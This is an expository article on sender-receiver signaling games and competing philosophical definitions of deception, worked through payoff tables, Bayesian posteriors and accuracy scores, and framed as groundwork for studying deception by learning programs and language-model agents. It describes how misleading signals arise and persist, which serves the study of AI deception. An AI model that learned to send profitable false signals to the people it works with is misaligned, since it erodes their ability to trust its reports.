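# Sender-Receiver Signaling Games as Minimal Settings for Studying Machine Deception

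## How a sender-receiver game works and why it is used to study deception

A sender-receiver game is a model of communication with two players. The sender observes a fact about the world, called the state, and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. How good the act is for each player depends on the state. Philosophers use these games to study how words get their meanings, economists use them to study advice from interested parties, and biologists use them to study mating displays and alarm calls. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have used robots, learning programs and language models as the players.

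Deception becomes possible when the two players' payoffs diverge, because the sender may then benefit from a message that leads the receiver to choose the wrong act. Philosophers disagree about what further conditions such a message must meet to count as deceptive.

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signaling game in *Convention* (1969), a book about how a practice can be conventional even though nobody agreed to it. The game models how a sound or a light could come to mean something without a prior language in which to agree on its meaning. In the book's foreword, W. V. Quine wrote that a kind of indifference marks a convention, since "big" could just as well have meant "small". *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account of convention as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

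### Lewis's game with two states

A sender-receiver game has a set of states with prior probabilities, a set of signals, a set of acts, and a payoff for each combination of state and act. In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, Freeborn (2025) also includes the two players' strategies. The sender's strategy gives the probability of sending each signal in each state, and the receiver's strategy gives the probability of choosing each act after each signal.

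*Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) gives an everyday example. A husband phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet, and her answer determines whether he brings an umbrella. To remove the ready-made meanings of words, suppose she answers with one of two tones, A or B, which initially mean nothing to either of them. Rain and dry weather are equally likely. Both players get 1 if he has an umbrella in the rain or none in dry weather, and 0 otherwise.

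Leaving out strategies that involve chance, each player has four, and the average payoff (the same for both) is easy to work out for every pairing:

| Sender | Umbrella on A only | Umbrella on B only | Always umbrella | Never umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in rain, B in dry | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B in rain, A in dry | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

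The two cells with a payoff of 1 are what Lewis called signaling systems. In each, every state gets its own signal and the receiver always does the right act. Nothing favors one system over the other, which is the indifference Quine had in mind. Both are also Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

Another equilibrium is the pair in which she always sends A and he never brings an umbrella. She gains nothing by varying her tones, because he ignores them, and he gains nothing by reacting to them, because she always sends the same one. This is called a pooling or babbling equilibrium, and the four cells at the bottom right are all of this type. Two players can get stuck in one even when their interests are identical and a perfectly good code is available, so a failure to communicate in these games doesn't prove that the players' interests conflict.

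How much a signal tells the receiver depends on the sender's whole strategy. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a state $s$ after a signal $m$, the posterior:

$$P(s \mid m) = \frac{P(s)\,\sigma(m \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s')\,\sigma(m \mid s')}$$

Here $P(s)$ is the prior and $\sigma(m \mid s)$ is the probability that the sender sends $m$ in state $s$. Suppose the wife sends A whenever it rains and on one dry day in four. Then the posterior probability of rain after A is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8. After B it is zero, since she never sends B in the rain. In a signaling system, the posterior after either tone is 1 for one state and 0 for the other, and under pooling it equals the prior.

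The change from prior to posterior also measures how much information a signal carries. Freeborn, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior for each state, then averages the results, using the posteriors as weights. By this measure, each tone in the signaling system carries one bit, while the careless sender's tone A carries about 0.28 bits. Tone A carries no more than that on rainy days, when it is true. The receiver cannot tell those days from the others, so each false A reduces the information carried by all the true ones.

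### How a signal comes to mean something

Lewis's players were rational agents with elaborate beliefs about each other. Skyrms kept the game but dropped these assumptions. *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) describes his version as focusing on how evolution, learning or imitation shapes strategies according to their success, in individuals that may be very unintelligent. This change is a large part of why the game suits machines, because researchers can study misleading signals without first settling whether the sender has intentions.

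The standard model of evolution here is the replicator dynamics. Picture a large population of senders and another of receivers, each individual with a fixed strategy. A strategy's share of its population grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})$$

where $x_i$ is the share of strategy $i$, $\pi_i$ its average payoff and $\bar{\pi}$ the average of the population. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, survey the results. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mixture ends in one of the two signaling systems. This is less general than it sounds. With three or more states, some populations settle into partial pooling, where one signal covers several states.

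Skyrms explains in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* why unequal priors can keep a signaling code from evolving, even with two states. Suppose it rains on three days in ten, senders signal at random, and receivers never carry umbrellas. These receivers are right 70 percent of the time, while a newcomer who acts on the random signals is right only half the time. Selection therefore removes the receivers that a code would need.

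Simple reinforcement is the corresponding model for two individuals who learn. The sender has an urn for each state, holding one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, holding one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the urn for the state or signal they observed and does what it indicates. If the act matches the state, each player returns the ball and adds another of the same kind. Otherwise, they just return it. So if the sender sends A on the first rainy day and the receiver takes an umbrella, the sender will send A on the next rainy day with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. With two equally likely states, this process provably reaches a signaling system with probability one, though it can be slow. When Skyrms and Barrett ran it for a million plays at a time, 99.7 percent of the runs ended with a cumulative success rate above 80 percent. Human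 players need far fewer plays, and Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018), in *David Lewis in the lab*, found that small groups of people quickly develop conventions of meaning in Lewis's game.

In a signaling system, signal A seems to mean rain because the sender sends it in rain and the receiver responds accordingly. Skyrms and Barrett point out that inferring meaning from use in this way fails for lies. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. If the flash means whatever it correlates with, it means "receptive female or hungry predator" and is never false. Skyrms and Barrett instead take the meaning from contexts in which sender and receiver have a common interest, here the real courtship of *Photinus*, and apply it in other contexts too. The predator's flash then means "receptive *Photinus* female" and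 is false. Other philosophers derive content differently, and the proposals give different results in difficult cases such as partial pooling, but they agree wherever players with common interests have reached a signaling system. An experimenter who wants to call a message false, and not merely unhelpful, needs some such way to establish its meaning.

### When the sender gains from a wrong act

Now let the sender's payoffs in one of the states change. Huttegger and colleagues discuss a game with the states high and low, and acts of the same names. The receiver wants the act to match the state. The sender always prefers the act high. The state is high with probability 0.4, and the averages they report fit these payoffs (sender first, receiver second):

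| | Act high | Act low |
|---|---|---|
| State high | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| State low | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

Under honest signaling, the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver acts on it. The sender then averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88 and the receiver 1. If the receiver keeps acting on the signals, the sender can do better by sending the "high" signal in both states, which brings 1 every time. But the receiver can then no longer tell the states apart, so the posterior for high falls back to 0.4, and acting on the signal yields an average of only 0.4. Always choosing low yields 0.6, so the receiver ignores the signal and does that, which leaves the sender with 0.48. Both are now worse off than under honest signaling, and neither can restore it alone.

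Following the signal can remain the receiver's better reply even if the sender sometimes lies. If the sender always reports the high state truthfully but sends the same signal in a fraction $q$ of the low states, the posterior probability of the high state after that signal is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6$q$), and following the signal is better as long as $q$ is below two thirds. But while the receiver follows the signal, each further lie gives the sender a payoff of 1 instead of 0.8, so the sender has no incentive to limit $q$, and the game has only pooling equilibria.

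Real or simulated players may not end up at the equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues describe a small population in which individuals die one at a time and newcomers mostly copy successful strategies. When random experiments are very rare, this population spends 57 percent of its time in perfect signaling and only 19 percent in equilibrium. Moving from pooling to honesty raises the sender's payoff from 0.48 to 0.88 and the receiver's from 0.6 to 1, whereas abandoning honesty raises the sender's payoff only from 0.88 to 1. In a small population, chance more readily produces the change with the larger gain. The effect fades as the population grows.

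A receiver can also keep responding to signals if its interests conflict with the sender's only occasionally. Skyrms and Barrett model capuchin monkeys, some of which give false predator alarms to scare others off food. The two players in the model first learn an honest alarm code by reinforcement. The sender then gets a chance to profit from a false alarm on a quarter of the plays. It usually learns to take that chance, with a success rate of about 0.9, and the receiver usually continues to flee at the alarm. Fleeing is sensible because a predator is present on half the plays and the sender lies on at most another quarter, so by Bayes' rule at least two-thirds of alarms are true. When the sender has opportunities to lie on well over a quarter of the plays, the lies eventually make the signals meaningless.

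All these signals are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff or commit anyone to anything, and the receiver can't verify them. A costly signal can keep the sender honest where cheap talk fails. In the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market, a qualification informs employers because it is harder for weak candidates to get. *Signaling* (Smaldino, 2024) gives the peacock's tail as the standard example from biology, since only a strong and healthy male can grow one.

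A signal's cost can support honesty even when it is the same for honest and dishonest senders. Suppose that in the game above the "high" signal costs the sender 0.3 in either state. In the high state, the sender still benefits from sending it, because the right act is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. In the low state, lying would gain the sender 0.2 but cost 0.3. Any cost between 0.2 and 1 makes honest signaling an equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues note that the costs observed in experiments and in the field are generally too low to sustain full honesty, and they suggest that partly reliable signaling may be more common. Cheap talk is the natural model for written or spoken messages, which cost almost nothing to send whether true or false.

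### What makes the setting minimal

To call a real capuchin's alarm deceptive, an observer has to find out what the call normally means, whether the caller had noticed a predator, and whether it got more food as a result. In a sender-receiver game, the experimenter doesn't have to infer any of this. The experimenter draws the state and so knows the truth, writes the payoff table and so knows what each player stands to gain, and can compute the receiver's best reply to any sender strategy.

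The experimenter can also vary the conflict of interest by itself. Raising the sender's payoff for the act "low" in the low state from 0.8 to 1.1, with the rest of the table unchanged, removes any reason for the sender to lie. If false messages persist after that change, they must have another explanation, such as error or habit.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, did this on a larger scale. They measured common interest by counting, in each state, the pairs of acts that the two players rank in opposite order. They then generated 1,500 random three-state games at each level of common interest and searched for equilibria in which the receiver uses informative signals. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest, and it was small but not zero even where the players' rankings were exactly reversed. The later study by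 Martínez and Godfrey-Smith found the same rise in 15 million simulations of the replicator dynamics, but communication at the lowest levels of common interest disappeared when they added mutation to the model. These results support the intuition that conflict of interest prevents communication as a general tendency, with exceptions.

Sender-receiver games give researchers control by leaving out much of ordinary communication. Smaldino notes that human sentences are often ambiguous, that their meaning depends on shared context, and that some researchers reject the neat division into sender and receiver because receivers actively extract information. A language-model agent working on a long task also differs from a player in these games, since it uses free language, takes many steps, and has goals that nobody has given it as a table of payoffs. If a program sends false and profitable messages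 in a game with two players and a handful of signals, it is unclear what this shows about such an agent, or which parts of the result would hold without the table.

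## Skyrms's three-state game and his definition of deception

Philosophers have traditionally held that one person deceives another by intentionally causing a false belief. Few players in signaling games fit that description. A firefly has no intentions about what other fireflies believe, and it would be hard to show that a small learning program has any. A misleading message also need not produce an outright belief. A big bet in poker, for example, may only make an opponent doubtful enough to fold. In his book *Signals* (2010), Skyrms therefore defined deception in terms of probabilities and payoffs alone. This is a definition of functional deception, which requires a misleading effect and a benefit but no intention.

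Skyrms defines deception as misinformation that the sender sends systematically and that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. This definition uses payoffs to separate deception from honest error, whereas the traditional definition uses intentions.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, restate the definition formally. Write $R(m)$ for the act that the receiver chooses after signal $m$, $a^*(s)$ for the act that is best for the receiver in state $s$, and $\pi_S$ and $\pi_R$ for the payoffs of sender and receiver. A sender who systematically sends $m$ in state $s$ deceives the receiver if

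$$P(s' \mid m) > P(s') \ \text{ for some } s' \neq s$$

$$\pi_S(s, R(m)) > \pi_S(s, a^*(s))$$

$$\pi_R(s, R(m)) < \pi_R(s, a^*(s))$$

The first line covers both kinds of misinformation. Probabilities sum to one, so if the actual state becomes less probable, some other state must become more probable. With two states, the reverse also holds. With three or more, a signal can make both the true state and a false one more probable by ruling out a third. Much of the dispute about Skyrms's definition concerns signals of this kind. The other two lines compare what the players get with what they would have got if the receiver had known the state.

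### A game in which vagueness pays

One of Skyrms's own examples has three states and three acts. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, print its payoffs and add a story about an imaginary animal species. (This Lewis is Peter Lewis, not the author of *Convention*.) The senders are females of three equally common types: terrestrial, amphibious and purely aquatic. The receivers are males, who cannot see a female's type and must choose where to mate. The female's payoff comes first:

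| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

When the female is aquatic, she and the male both prefer the water. Terrestrial and amphibious females do best on the beach, but the male would rather take a terrestrial female to dry land and an amphibious one to the water. If each type had its own signal, the male would get 10 every time, an aquatic female would get 10, and the other two types would get 2 each.

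Suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. By Bayes' rule, after the shared signal the male assigns probability 1/2 to the female being terrestrial and 1/2 to her being amphibious. Dry land and water are then each worth 5 to him on average, and the beach is worth 8, so he chooses the beach. The female gets 10 and he gets 8. After the other signal he chooses the water, and both get 10. This is an equilibrium because the male is making his best reply and females of every type get the highest payoff the game offers.

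Skyrms counts the shared signal as deceptive. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though she is not. She gets 10 and the male gets 8, whereas she would have got 2 and he would have got 10 if he had known her type. She also sends the signal every time, as part of a stable strategy. The same reasoning applies to terrestrial females, with the two types exchanged.

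### Ruling out a false state

Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea that a deceptive signal is a misleading one from which the sender benefits, but they deny that this signal misleads anybody. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn over the third, which is empty. Your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), and you now know more about the ball than before. If the ball is under the second cup, the probability of a false state (the first cup) has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, just as it does for the male who hears from an amphibious female. If seeing the empty cup doesn't mislead you, then the female withholds information from the male without misleading him.

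In Skyrms's definition, whether a signal carries misinformation depends only on the probabilities, which are identical in both cases. Unlike the cup, the female profits from the male's uncertainty, but payoffs enter the definition only through its other conditions.

His test can also count each of two steps as misinformation but not the overall change. Suppose the first state is the true one, and a piece of evidence moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This is misinformation by his test because the second state, which is false, has become more probable. A second piece of evidence then moves them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which is also misinformation because the third state has become more probable. Over both steps, however, the true state rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and both false states fall from 1/3 to 1/4, so the overall change is not misinformation.

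### Measuring accuracy

Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate, taken as a whole. Statisticians developed rules for scoring accuracy in order to grade forecasts, and philosophers have since adopted them. Two of the best known are the logarithmic rule and the Brier rule:

$$L = -\log_2 P(s) \qquad\qquad B = \big(1 - P(s)\big)^2 + \sum_{s' \neq s} P(s')^2$$

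Here $s$ is the true state. Both rules measure inaccuracy, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and higher scores are worse. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the true state. The Brier rule also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the false states, and the score is worse if most of that probability is on one of them.

The following scores are for the case in which the female is amphibious:

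| Male's probabilities (terrestrial, amphibious, aquatic) | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), before any signal | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (7/9, 2/9, 0) | 2.17 | 1.21 |
| (3/5, 2/5, 0) | 1.32 | 0.72 |

The shared signal produces the second row, which is an improvement by either rule. Fallis and Lewis add that every other measure in the literature gives the same result in this case.

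The third row comes from another equilibrium of the same game, which Fallis and Lewis offer as a genuine case of deception. Terrestrial females send signal A with probability 7/9 and signal B with probability 2/9. Amphibious females reverse these probabilities, and aquatic females always send C. The signals work as if A meant "terrestrial" and B meant "amphibious", with 22 percent of each of these two types claiming to be the other. After A, the male's expected payoff is 8 from the beach and about 7.8 from dry land, so he still chooses the beach, as he does after B. If an amphibious female sends A, the probability of her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and both scores get worse.

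The fall in the true state's probability doesn't by itself show that the receiver's beliefs became less accurate, because the signal also correctly rules out the aquatic type. Fallis and Lewis therefore give an argument that doesn't depend on a particular measure of accuracy. The distribution (2/3, 1/3, 0) is clearly more accurate than (7/9, 2/9, 0), since it gives more probability to the true state and no more to any false one. But (2/3, 1/3, 0) is no more accurate than the starting point. It gives the true state the same 1/3 and puts the rest on a single false state, which at best leaves accuracy unchanged. So (7/9, 2/9, 0) must be less accurate than the starting point.

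The signal does seem to mislead, but it is less clear that the sender benefits *from misleading*. The male goes to the beach after A, B, or the vague signal of the first equilibrium, and the payoffs are the same each time. An amphibious female gets 10 whether she sends A or B. Fallis and Lewis concede that the replicator dynamics would neither increase nor reduce her use of A. They reply that the game has a family of equilibria with misleading signals, and that no other strategy would give her a higher payoff. This explains why nothing removes the misleading signal, but not why it would arise.

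The last row of the table shows a difficulty for the general approach. Terrestrial females send A with probability 3/5 and amphibious ones with probability 2/5, which is also an equilibrium. When an amphibious female sends A, the male's probabilities become more accurate by the logarithmic rule but less accurate by the Brier rule. In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) objects that Fallis and Lewis leave such cases undecided, that philosophers have not agreed on a rule, and that a field biologist could hardly apply one to an animal. The last objection is weaker for an artificial game, where the experimenter can compute the scores. But the rules still disagree, so experimenters who report that a signal was misleading should say which rule they used, at least when there are more than two states.

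### Whether every signal could deceive

Skyrms used his definition to argue against Immanuel Kant, who held that universal deception is impossible because a policy of lying whenever it pays would defeat itself if everyone followed it. Other philosophers had already answered that universal deception involves no logical contradiction, and Skyrms made the stronger claim that it can be an equilibrium. The mating game doesn't quite show this, since the aquatic females reveal their type exactly. He therefore modified the game so that every signal is deceptive by his definition, because each one rules out some false state and thereby raises the probability of another.

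The shell game applies here as well. Fallis and Lewis point out that every signal in the modified game leaves the receiver with more accurate probabilities than before, so the receiver is never misled. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, had similarly said that the signals only fail to make the receiver as well informed as she could have been. He allowed that this is deception in Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's wider sense, and that Skyrms has refuted Kant in that sense. But most philosophers, including Kant, would call it keeping someone in the dark rather than deceiving them.

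If deception requires a loss of accuracy, no choice of payoffs can make a signal deceptive every time it is sent at equilibrium. The receiver's probabilities at equilibrium match what senders actually do, so after a signal, all the probability lies on the states in which senders sometimes use it. The probabilities of those states now sum to one, and before the signal they summed to at most one, so at least one of them has not fallen. Under the logarithmic rule, the signal does not mislead the receiver in that state. There is also such a state under the Brier rule, and under any other rule that gives calibrated probabilities the best expected score. In the equilibrium with 7/9 and 2/9, for instance, signal A misleads the male about amphibious females but informs him about terrestrial ones. Signals could mislead every time only if receivers had not yet adjusted to the senders' behavior.

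### When the sender's benefit explains nothing

Fallis and Lewis also object to the way Skyrms measures the sender's benefit. Their example has only the first two types of female, again equally common, and different payoffs:

| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Terrestrial females send A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. Amphibious females send A with probability 3/8, B with probability 3/8 and C with probability 1/4. After A, the male thinks the female is twice as likely to be terrestrial as amphibious, and he chooses dry land. Only amphibious females send B, so after B he infers that she is amphibious and chooses the water. Both types send C equally often, so he learns nothing about her type from it and chooses the beach.

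When an amphibious female sends A, the probability of her true type falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is misleading by any measure because there are only two states. She gets 4 and the male gets 0, whereas if he had known her type, she would have got 0 and he would have got 10. This meets all of Skyrms's conditions on probabilities and payoffs. But she could have got 12 by sending C, which misleads nobody, so it is hard to see what her sending A has to do with the benefits of sending it.

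Evolution gives no better explanation. An amphibious female earns 4.5 on average from her mixture of signals but only 4 from A, so under the replicator dynamics she sends A less and less often. Comparing whole strategies is also inconclusive, because the result depends on how the population signaled before. The strategy earns a female of unknown type about 8.3 on average, while full honesty would earn 6 and sending the same signal in both states would earn 12. Adopting the strategy would therefore have benefited a population that used to be honest, but not one that used to reveal nothing. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the misleading signal might be deceptive or accidental, and that Skyrms's baseline cannot distinguish the two.

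A defender of Skyrms could reply that he requires the sender to send the signal systematically, and that a habit which selection is removing isn't systematic. This may well be the right reading. But whether the signal counts as deceptive would then depend on the undefined word "systematically", rather than on the payoff conditions as intended.

The baseline can also exclude a signal that looks plainly deceptive. In another game from Fallis and Lewis, all three types would like the male to know exactly what they are, but they have only two signals:

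| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Amphibious | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

At first, terrestrial females send A and the others send B. The male takes A senders to dry land and B senders to the beach, where an amphibious female gets a payoff of 2. If she sends A instead, she gets 5 and the male gets nothing, so selection favors amphibious females that send A. Once they send A two times in seven, the male's probabilities after A are 7/9 for terrestrial, 2/9 for amphibious and 0 for the third type, which are misleading when the female is amphibious. Skyrms's definition doesn't count this as deception, because she gets 5 but would have got 10 if the male had known her type.

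This is a better example than the mixed equilibrium because the false signal changes what the male does, the change benefits the sender, and that benefit explains why the signal spreads. The relevant comparison is with the other signals open to her, which never included full disclosure. Fallis and Lewis do not turn this into a finished definition. They say that a sender can benefit in several ways, which need not coincide, and that nobody yet has necessary and sufficient conditions for when a misleading signal is no accident. Other philosophers have responded to the same problems by defining deception through the stability of the signaling practice or a sender's departure from the usual use of a signal.

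### The firefly

If every amphibious female in the last game comes to send A, the male's probabilities after A are (1/2, 1/2, 0). The signal is then true but vague, and it no longer misleads him. The same thing can happen with the *Photinus* mating flash that predatory *Photuris* females copy. The biologist James Lloyd investigated this mimicry, which Skyrms treats as the paradigm of deception. *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) also uses it as its case study of deception.

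To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose that at a given spot a male has an 80 percent chance of finding no signaling female, a 15 percent chance of a receptive *Photinus* and a 5 percent chance of a hungry *Photuris*. A flash rules out the first possibility and raises the other two in proportion, to 75 and 25 percent. If the flash comes from a *Photuris*, the probability of the true state has risen from 5 to 25 percent. The logarithmic score improves from 4.32 to 2 and the Brier score from 1.57 to 1.13.

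Fallis and Lewis accept that, at equilibrium, the predator's flash is sneaky but neither misleading nor deceptive. It did mislead when the mimicry first arose, because a flash then made a mate seem much more likely than a predator. Birch considers their conclusion about equilibrium a serious problem, since biologists treat this kind of mimicry as a core example of deception and a definition meant for their use ought to include it.

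Birch writes that the flash makes the male's probabilities more accurate by any of the usual measures, but this is not always true of the Brier rule. If predators are rarer, and the three states have chances of 80 percent, 19 percent (a mate) and 1 percent (a predator), then after a flash the male's probabilities are 95 percent for a mate and 5 percent for a predator. When it is a predator, the logarithmic score still improves, from 6.64 to 4.32, but the Brier score worsens from 1.66 to 1.81, because almost all the probability is now on one false state. By the Brier rule, then, a sufficiently rare mimic misleads even at equilibrium. This is unlikely to persuade Fallis and Lewis, who argued against the Brier rule in an earlier paper. Anyone who agrees with them that ruling out a false state can never mislead also has a reason to reject the rule.

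The firefly can also be counted as deceptive if we drop the requirement that a deceptive signal misleads. Skyrms and Barrett in effect do this, since on their account of meaning the predator's flash is false whatever probabilities the males have come to assign. Artiga and Paternotte (2023) also rely on false content in *Deception as Mimicry*. On their account, a trait is deceptive if its function is to partially copy some model and thereby put the receiver in the same representational state as the model would, but with false content. The trait need not be a signal, so the account covers stick insects as well as fireflies. Applying it requires establishing what the receiver represents and what the trait is for, neither of which can be computed from a payoff table as a posterior can.

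### Whether the receiver has to lose

Skyrms's definition requires that the receiver be made worse off, but he did not insist on this condition. Birch reports that Skyrms suggested calling deception strong when the receiver is worse off and weak when it isn't.

Whether the male loses depends on the comparison. In the first mating game, he gets 8 on the beach, less than the 10 he would get if he knew the female's type. Over all three types he averages 8.7. If females sent no signals, he would always choose the water and average 6.7, so he is better off with the signals that Skyrms calls deceptive than with none.

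Biologists often define deception as requiring a loss to the receiver because this lets them avoid the question of what an animal signal means. John Maynard Smith and David Harper, for example, describe a signal that always produces the same response, which usually benefits receivers. They call its use deceptive when that response benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Birch notes that without this last condition, any mutually beneficial signal sent in more than one state would count as deceptive.

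Fallis and Lewis argue that deception need not harm the receiver, since people tell white lies to spare others embarrassment or upsetting news. They add that the payoff conditions are meant to explain why the sender sends the signal, and a loss to the receiver doesn't help explain that. Artiga and Paternotte argue that the sender need not benefit either, since people sometimes tell lies that leave them worse off and help others. They also mention a chimpanzee named Yeroen, who hurt his hand in a fight with a rival and afterwards limped only when the rival was around. This looks like deception even though nobody knows whether the rival lost anything by it.

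Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal that deceives others for the benefit of those deceived, so they invented examples. Birch offers a real one, a bird called the southern pied babbler. Adults give a "purr" call when they bring food, and nestlings learn to associate the call with feeding by the age of 14 days. After the young leave the nest, adults also purr without food just after an alarm call, which draws the young toward the adult and away from the predator. It isn't known whether calling puts the adult at any disadvantage, so Birch claims only that the deception is cooperative and may be altruistic.

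By his own definition, a signal is deceptive if it makes a state other than the actual one more probable, the receiver responds as it does because that response is beneficial in that other state, and the sender's strategy persists at least partly because of the response. The definition requires neither a gain nor a loss. For example, young babblers approach a purring adult because purring has meant food, and male fireflies approach a flash because real females flash. In the first mating game, by contrast, going to the beach benefits the male with both amphibious and terrestrial females, so neither the vague signal nor the mixed one exploits a response suited to a different state.

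Applied to the cases above, the three definitions disagree more than their common vocabulary suggests:

| Signal | Skyrms | Fallis and Lewis | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague signal from an amphibious female | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Signal A from an amphibious female, 7/9 equilibrium | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Signal A from an amphibious female, two-signal game | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
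| Predator's flash at equilibrium | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |

For experiments with artificial players, there is a good case for leaving the receiver's loss out of the definition of deception and reporting it separately. Both the loss and the alternative it is measured against are easy to compute from the payoff table. A sender that misleads a receiver for the receiver's own good has still learned to produce false impressions, and their interests may later diverge.

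## Games in which misleading signals spread, and whether deception must undermine trust

In Fallis and Lewis's two-signal mating game, males take females who send A to dry land and females who send B to the beach. An amphibious female gets a payoff of 2 if she sends B, as aquatic females do, and 5 if she imitates terrestrial females by sending A.

Let $x$ be the share of amphibious females who send A. Their average payoff is $5x + 2(1-x) = 2 + 3x$, so the replicator dynamics give

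$$\dot{x} = x\,\big(5 - (2 + 3x)\big) = 3x(1-x)$$

Once a few imitators exist, $x$ keeps growing toward 1, where every amphibious female sends A.

The males never have a reason to resist. After A, their probabilities for the three types are

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+x},\ \frac{x}{1+x},\ 0\right)$$

On average, dry land is then worth $10/(1+x)$ to a male, the water is worth $10x/(1+x)$, and the beach is worth 2. Dry land is therefore best as long as $x$ is below 1. After B, the beach is best whatever $x$ is. Fallis and Lewis remark that a male who discovers the imitation still has no reason to change his behavior.

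### A misleading signal that stops misleading

Suppose the female is amphibious and sends A. By the logarithmic rule, she misleads the male if the probability he assigns to her true type falls below the prior of 1/3, which happens when $x/(1+x) < 1/3$, or $x < 1/2$. By the Brier rule, where a higher score is worse, she misleads him if his score rises above its prior value of 2/3. His score after A is $2/(1+x)^2$, so this happens when $x < \sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 0.73.

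| Share of imitators ($x$) | Probabilities after A (terrestrial, amphibious) | Logarithmic (1.58 before A) | Brier (0.67 before A) | Male's average payoff in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91, 0.09 | 3.46 | 1.65 | 7.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1.58 | 0.89 | 7.00 |
| 0.73 | 0.58, 0.42 | 1.24 | 0.67 | 6.85 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 6.67 |

The imitation misleads most when it is rare, because males then take A as near proof of a terrestrial female. But males lose most at the end, when A no longer misleads them by either rule. Even then, they do better by responding to signals than the 4.67 they would average without any.

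Under the logarithmic rule, B starts to mislead when A stops. An amphibious female who still sends B when $x$ is above 1/2 leaves the male thinking that she is probably aquatic, and the probability of her true type drops below 1/3. It would be strange to call this deception, because she gets a payoff of 2 when she could have had 5, and selection is removing her habit. This is why Fallis and Lewis require that a deceptive signal benefit the sender as well as mislead.

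By their account, deception can be a temporary phase of learning. An experimenter who examined only the first and last strategies in this game would find signals that are vague but truthful. The same could happen with learning programs, so it is worth recording what a sender does throughout training, not just at the end.

The game also shows that deception doesn't require a sharp conflict of interest. Males and females agree on the best act for every type and differ only over second-best acts. The amphibious female imitates because she has no signal of her own. If she had a third signal, and males responded to it by choosing the water, both would get 10 and she would have no reason to send A. An experimenter who gives a program too few signals may create the incentive to mislead.

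### Uses that would destroy the signal if they became common

Deception is often thought to depend on honesty. The philosopher J. L. Mackie observed that people who deceive too often will likely find that it stops working. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, bases a definition on a similar idea. He calls a use of a signal "maintaining" if it helps to keep senders and receivers using the signal, and "non-maintaining" if it would undermine that practice if it became more common. He holds that non-maintaining uses are deceptive.

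One of Godfrey-Smith's examples is a male vervet monkey that gives false alarm calls to hinder the arrival of a rival. True alarms give other monkeys a reason to respond, and the false ones exploit it. Fireflies fit the same pattern. But in Skyrms's three-state game, terrestrial and amphibious females share a vague signal, and both types contribute equally to maintaining it by using it. Godfrey-Smith concludes that these females merely decline to tell the whole truth. His proposal is consistent with the usual view that fireflies deceive, doesn't count vagueness as deception, and needs no rule for scoring accuracy.

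Fallis and Lewis make the idea precise by counting the use of a signal in a state as non-maintaining if sending it more often in that state, with the rest of the sender's strategy unchanged, would at some point give the receiver a better reply than his present one. In the earlier game with high and low states, sending "high" in low states is non-maintaining. The receiver does well to act on the signal until the sender uses it in more than two-thirds of the low states, and beyond that he should ignore it.

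Imitation in the two-signal game doesn't have this effect. Dry land remains a best reply to A as $x$ rises to 1, so the imitation is a maintaining use, even though it misleads males and spreads because it increases the sender's payoff. Fallis and Lewis conclude that a deceptive use can be a maintaining one.

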